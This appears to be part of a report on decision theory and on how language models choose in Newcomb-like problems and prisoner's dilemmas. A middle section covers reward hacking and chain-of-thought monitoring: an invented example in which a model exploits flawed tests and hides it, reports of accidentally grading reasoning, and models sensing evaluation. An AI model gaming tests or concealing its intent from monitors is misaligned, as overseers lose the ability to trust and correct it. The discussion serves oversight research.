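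*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a very wide class of learning methods converges to performative stability, possibly as a mixture of models. The result holds for any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, where regret is the amount by which the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best single model on the same data. Retraining with ordinary methods therefore tends to settle down, but the solution it reaches can be far from the best. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, also stresses that the optimal model need not be stable. A company that found the optimal model and then retrained it in the usual way could end up with a worse one.

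### Rewarding the reasoning

So far the reward has depended on what a system does or tends to do, but Z. can also judge Adam's reasons. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that tries something similar. After each act, the environment simulates the system with the same history, except that all past rewards are 0. The system gets 1 if the simulation takes the same act and −1 otherwise, so it does better when past rewards don't affect its choices.

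The environment checks only what the system would have done in the simulation, where all rewards are 0, and not why it acts. A system can therefore act because of its rewards and still earn them. For example, a simple learner might take its first act whenever all acts look equally good. It would always take that act if the rewards were 0, so the environment rewards it for doing so and it learns to prefer the act. It now acts because of the rewards and still earns 1 every time. By contrast, a system that guesses the pattern and decides to ignore its rewards for as long as they fit the guess may lose the reward. The zero rewards in the simulation don't fit its guess, so it may act differently there.

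Companies face a more practical version of the problem when they train language models. Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to detect misbehavior. They could also reward the model for reasoning well, but the written reasoning is itself something the model produces, and training can change it without changing how the model behaves. Here is an invented example in which a model can solve a programming task honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the tests:

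| What the model does | Reward for the result alone | Reward with a penalty for writing about cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 6 | 6 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 10 | 2 |
| Cheats and doesn't mention it | 10 | 10 |

The penalty makes honest work better than open cheating, but hidden cheating still earns the most. If the grader could detect cheating from the result, a penalty for the cheating itself would lower the rewards in the last two rows to 2 and make honest work the best option.

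This case differs from Newcomb's problem because the reward depends only on the model's output, and an ordinary learner can find the combination of text and act that earns the most reward. It also differs from Z.'s offer, since Gaifman stipulates that Z. is a perfect reasoner, and Adam can't get the bonus by writing a false reason. OpenAI discusses this as a monitoring problem, and the comparison with Z. is this report's own.

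OpenAI has reported evidence of the problem, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*. The company says that training the chain of thought to meet specific criteria, such as not thinking about cheating, may improve performance in the short run but doesn't eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of its most advanced models.

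On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. They also recommend that graders penalize attempts to exploit the tests. The rule about access to reasoning is a recommendation, so it doesn't establish that no grader has ever had that access.

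OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some training runs had accidentally graded chains of thought, despite an existing company policy against grading them directly. A new automated system found these runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well it could monitor the affected models, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

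Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had the same problem. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of chains of thought in Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after noticing that first error.

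Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect measures of it: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes increase the first, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

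## Testing how language models choose in these problems

Training can push a model toward taking one box or two, so we can only find out how a model chooses by testing it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in a prisoner's dilemma, telling each model how similar the other player was to it.

### Cooperating with a similar player

Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Kundu and colleagues instructed each model to maximize its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was X percent similar to its own, where similarity means how alike the two are in reasoning about the same strategic problem. They also told it that both agents would see this information and that each was trying to maximize its own total. X ran from 0 to 100 in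 steps of 10, with 10 samples per model at each level.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps sharply from 0 to 100 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Climbs from 0 to 100 percent over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0 to 100 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 percent when similarity is 80 percent, then falls to 0 |
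| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at 0 |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent similarity. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Whether 60 percent is enough for an evidential decision theorist depends on what the percentage means. Suppose it is the probability p that the two choices match. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 3 − 2p, so cooperating is better if p is above 75 percent. But suppose instead that the other player copies the model's choice with probability b and otherwise chooses independently, cooperating with probability q:

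Cooperate: 2b + (1 − b) × 2q

Defect: b + (1 − b) × (1 + 2q)

The difference is 2b − 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 50 percent, whatever q is. Kundu and colleagues' formal model uses this second reading. A shared strategy is an equilibrium in this model if no player would gain by switching, given that each other player also switches with probability b. At b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the players choose the best strategy they could share, as Hofstadter's superrational players do.

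A switch between 60 and 80 percent is consistent with both readings, but changing the payoffs can distinguish them. In one further version, mutual cooperation paid each player 5 points instead of 2, and defecting alone paid 6 instead of 3. In another, these payoffs were 10 and 11. The threshold for cooperating falls to 20 and 10 percent on the copying reading, but only to 60 and 55 percent on the matching reading. In these versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10 to 30 percent, which fits only the copying reading.

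The models follow the formula less well when there are three players. Each can contribute one unit to a pool, which grows by half and is split equally. Contributing therefore has a net cost of half a unit, and each other contributor adds half a unit to a player's payoff, so the threshold is again 50 percent similarity. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 percent of the time, and Claude never contributed at all. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50 percent similarity, the chance that both other players contribute is only 25 percent. That may explain the models' choices, but it isn't a good reason to hold back, because a player also benefits when only one of the others contributes.

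### One model, two arguments

Claude Haiku 4.5's 70 percent cooperation rate at 80 percent similarity doesn't measure how strongly the model favors one theory, because its written reasoning gave a causal argument in some samples and a correlation-based one in others. In one sample, the reasoning was that both players are rational and have the same dominant option, so both should defect. In another, the model calculated on the matching reading that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and it cooperated. At 100 percent similarity, its reasoning treated the similarity itself as a reason to expect mutual defection, because if defecting is dominant and both players reason identically, both will defect.

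Kindness could also explain cooperation. As Schwarz noted, someone who cares about her twin can cooperate under causal decision theory. Kundu and colleagues had another model search the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. The player's own payoff was important throughout, and arguments like Hofstadter's appeared in up to 96 percent of samples at high similarity, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. This is decent evidence against the kindness explanation, although a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice. Newcomb's problem would be a useful second check, because the predictor gains nothing if the model takes one box.

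The models' response to random numbers is harder to explain. In another experiment, the researchers told the models that the similarity score came from comparing two random sequences of die rolls or coin tosses. Such a score is no evidence about the other player, so an evidential decision theorist should ignore it. Gemini and Claude cooperated anyway. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the score as noise, though when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

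Scores based on the models' real answers to test questions produced equally odd results. Five models playing each other averaged 1.73 points, most of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, when the scores were based on how often they agreed about moral dilemmas. They averaged 1.02 when the scores came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The same models cooperated or defected depending on which test the scores came from, though neither test measured how they play this game.

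### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

An older approach is to ask models about the theory. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others published a dataset of multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems, which has since grown into DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, DTBench has 537 questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. Guessing at random would score 40 percent on them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answer.

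The capability questions are now too easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98 percent of them right. The index sensibly leaves out the attitude questions, since a model can know what each theory recommends without following either.

On the attitude questions, more capable models tend to favor evidential decision theory. Kundu and colleagues cite this finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 and note that Oesterheld's group first established the trend. Most of the questions can't distinguish evidential from functional decision theory, so the finding is less informative than it sounds. Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. Excluding some flawed ones, there were 17, and the two theories clearly gave different answers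 on only three.

The flawed questions accounted for another 16 of the model's answers. Cooper calls these questions confounded because someone can give the "causal" answer without accepting causal decision theory. In an example from the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program Alice is writing will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. That counts as a causal answer, but an evidential decision theorist might also think Alice doesn't need a warning.

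Researchers can also ask models which theory they prefer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. If those answers are sincere, it would be wrong to conclude from a high evidential score on DTBench that either model prefers evidential decision theory.

Some tests are scored on the assumption that one choice is rational. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has agents built from the same model play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and counts a higher defection rate as more rational. A model that knew it was facing a copy, and cooperated because its own choice was evidence of what the copy would choose, would score as less rational.

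### Items that separate the rules

To find out which rule a model follows, we need problems where the rules select different options. The table below applies five rules to problems from earlier sections. In the Irrational Man, the agent is certain that exactly one option is rational and that the agent will choose that option. The diagonal rule treats each prediction as a prediction of the rational choice.

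| Problem | Evidential | Causal | Spencer | MaxRat | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| Frustrater | Envelope | Box A or B | Envelope | Envelope | Envelope |
| Irrational Man | Two boxes | Depends on credences | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Irrational Man, with a bonus only for taking one box when two is rational | Two boxes | One box, unless nearly sure that one box is rational | Two boxes | One box | Two boxes |
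| Amelia, 80 percent sure she will take a | b | a | a | b | b |
| Casey, 99 percent sure he will take c | d | d | d | d | d |
| Imogen, sure she will take j | j | i | j | j | j |

Newcomb's problem, the Frustrater and Amelia's envelopes together distinguish four patterns, though no single row does. For example, an agent that takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem, the envelope in the Frustrater and b in Amelia's envelopes fits only MaxRat.

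Casey's envelopes can't show which of the five rules a model follows, because an agent following any of them would choose d. The original Irrational Man is only slightly more useful. An agent following Gaifman's principle also takes two boxes, as does a model that overlooks the bonus or just prefers $20 to $10. The version with the one-sided bonus is a better test, because MaxRat leads to a different choice there than Gaifman's principle and the diagonal rule do.

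The evidential and diagonal columns are identical, so these problems don't distinguish the two rules. The arbiter's boxes would distinguish them if the agent thought that both options were equally likely to be the rational one but that it would probably choose irrationally. The evidential rule would then favor two boxes, while the diagonal rule would still favor one.

Some of these problems are difficult to give to a language model. Amelia's problem separates the rules only if she expects to take *a*. If she is undecided, every rule in the table chooses *b*. We could run the problem 100 times and tell the model how often it took *a*, but this might change what it does next. The Frustrater is difficult because a model's answers usually involve some random sampling, which works like the coin toss that the example has to exclude, so the question must specify that the predictor foresees the sampled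 answer. Kundu and colleagues let their models answer with probabilities, which works for the prisoner's dilemma but would not work for the Frustrater.

Testing consistency may be more useful for the Irrational Man. Cooper and colleagues have a separate benchmark that checks, for instance, whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A. One could similarly ask a model which of Adam's options are permissible, what Z. would pay for each, and whether the permissible options are exactly the best ones. No model can answer all three consistently while accepting the usual view of permissibility, so the answers would show whether a model gives up that view or just miscalculates.

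### Famous puzzles

A model may take one box because it was trained on text that recommends doing so. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that all the major models take one box, though its author says the check wasn't rigorous. It suggests the models' training text as one possible reason.

Changing the amounts in Newcomb's problem is a simple way to test whether a model is repeating a familiar answer. If the transparent box contains $990,000 and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking only the opaque box has an evidential expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an evidential expected value of $1,000,000. The evidential and causal rules both recommend taking both boxes, so a model that still takes one is probably repeating the familiar answer. This version can't show which of the two rules a model follows.

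Models also recognize disguised puzzles. In the Kimi experiment, one prompt described two vendors who each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. Kimi K2.6 immediately identified this as a prisoner's dilemma, remarked that many such puzzles are designed to elicit cooperation when the opponent is a copy, and then chose to cooperate. That choice is at least as much evidence of what Kimi thought the question was for as of its decision theory. Removing samples with remarks like this wouldn't solve the problem, because models don't always mention that they suspect a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of awareness of being evaluated, which the model doesn't always put into words.

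### Wording

Kundu and colleagues first told the models only that they were "X% similar" to their opponent. Some models took this to mean similar style or values, others that the two players' answers were correlated, and others that both players' answers came from the same probability distribution. These readings can lead to different choices under the same decision rule, so the researchers rewrote the prompt.

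Even with the clearer wording, the models chose differently depending on whether the prompt described the players as similar or different. Being 20 percent different should mean the same as being 80 percent similar, but Claude defected at every level when the prompt used "different", and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. Claude's odd drop in cooperation at high similarity also disappeared when the prompt named a benchmark as the source of the score. If a model's choice changes when the evidence and payoffs stay the same, we can't attribute the change to any of the rules in the table.

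The samples are also small. A model that cooperates 80 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance of cooperating in all ten samples. The small sample size matters little for GPT-5.4 mini, which defected at all eleven levels, but a 70 percent rate in a single cell is quite uncertain. The researchers also chose most of the models partly to keep costs down, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems.

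### What models say and what they do

The points in these games are only numbers in a prompt and have no effect on the model, except in the Kimi experiment, where they determined how training changed it. The researchers had Kimi K2.6 play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself, and reinforced answers that earned more than average against the other answers in the same group. After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way.

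Training a model's choices can change its stated views, which suggests that the two are connected but doesn't show that we can predict the choices from the views. The stated views also depended on how the researchers asked about them. After training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating with a twin is irrational, up from none. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favor cooperating, recommends irrational behavior in the same problem, Kimi never said yes, before or after training.

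### What a score can rule out

A model's choices can be strong evidence that it isn't following a particular rule. GPT-5.4 mini defects even when told that the other player is 100 percent similar to it, and it still defects when the payoffs or the wording change. If it accepts what it is told, it isn't following the evidential rule in this game.

It is much harder to show that a model does follow a particular rule. If it gives the evidential answer to 80 percent of a set of questions, it might follow the evidential rule on most topics, switch between arguments from one sample to the next as Claude Haiku does, or follow functional decision theory, which usually gives the same answers. We could separate the first two possibilities by repeating each question many times, but to test the third we would need questions on which the two theories disagree, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent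 boxes. Likewise, GPT-5.4 mini's defections fit MaxRat and Spencer's rule as well as they fit the causal rule. If it also took one of the Frustrater's boxes instead of the $40 envelope, that would favor the causal rule over the other two.
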